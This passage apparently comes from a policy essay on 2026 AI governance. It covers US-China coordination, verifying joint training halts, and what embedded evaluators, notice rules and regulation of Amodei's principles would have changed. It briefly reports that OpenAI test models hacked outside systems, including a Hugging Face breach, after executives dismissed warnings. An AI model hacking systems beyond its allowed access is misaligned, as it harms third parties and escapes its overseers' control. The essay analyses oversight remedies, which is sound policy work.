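An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei would address this by restricting China's access to chips and data centres and protecting model weights from theft, while also seeking some coordination on safety. After a September summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Days later, Trump still dismissed broader cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Either country could use a hotline to announce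 a halt, but confirming it would require inspectors or meters in the other's data centres, and both would have to accept some risk of losing secrets. Halts of a few weeks wouldn't need such checks if the American lead is as long as Amodei thinks.

### What would have changed in 2026

Embedded evaluators might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. An outsider with a duty to report incidents could have told OpenAI's leaders in early July what one of their teams had noticed in May. The warning might not have been enough, since Basu cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. A body with the power to suspend the tests would have been a better safeguard. A review before release would have missed the problem, because OpenAI never meant to release the model.

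In August, OpenAI and Anthropic may have been halting reinforcement learning at the same time, with neither able to rely on the other. If an agreement had already named both companies, they could have halted jointly, perhaps for longer, with evaluators to confirm it.

A deposit would have done little to stop Anthropic from dropping its promise in February if the deposit's terms had included the promise's exception for careless rivals. An agreement conditional on those rivals joining would have been more useful, because it would have addressed the company's main reason for dropping the promise. A rule requiring 90 days' notice before any framework change takes effect would have been much easier to adopt, and it would have kept Anthropic's new AI research threshold of 8 July from applying to the models the company assessed a week later.

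If it had been law, Amodei's fifth principle would probably have made the most difference in November. Anthropic had just declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, and had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. A regulator would have set the standard they had to meet before pretraining could start, and would have held OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the same standard.
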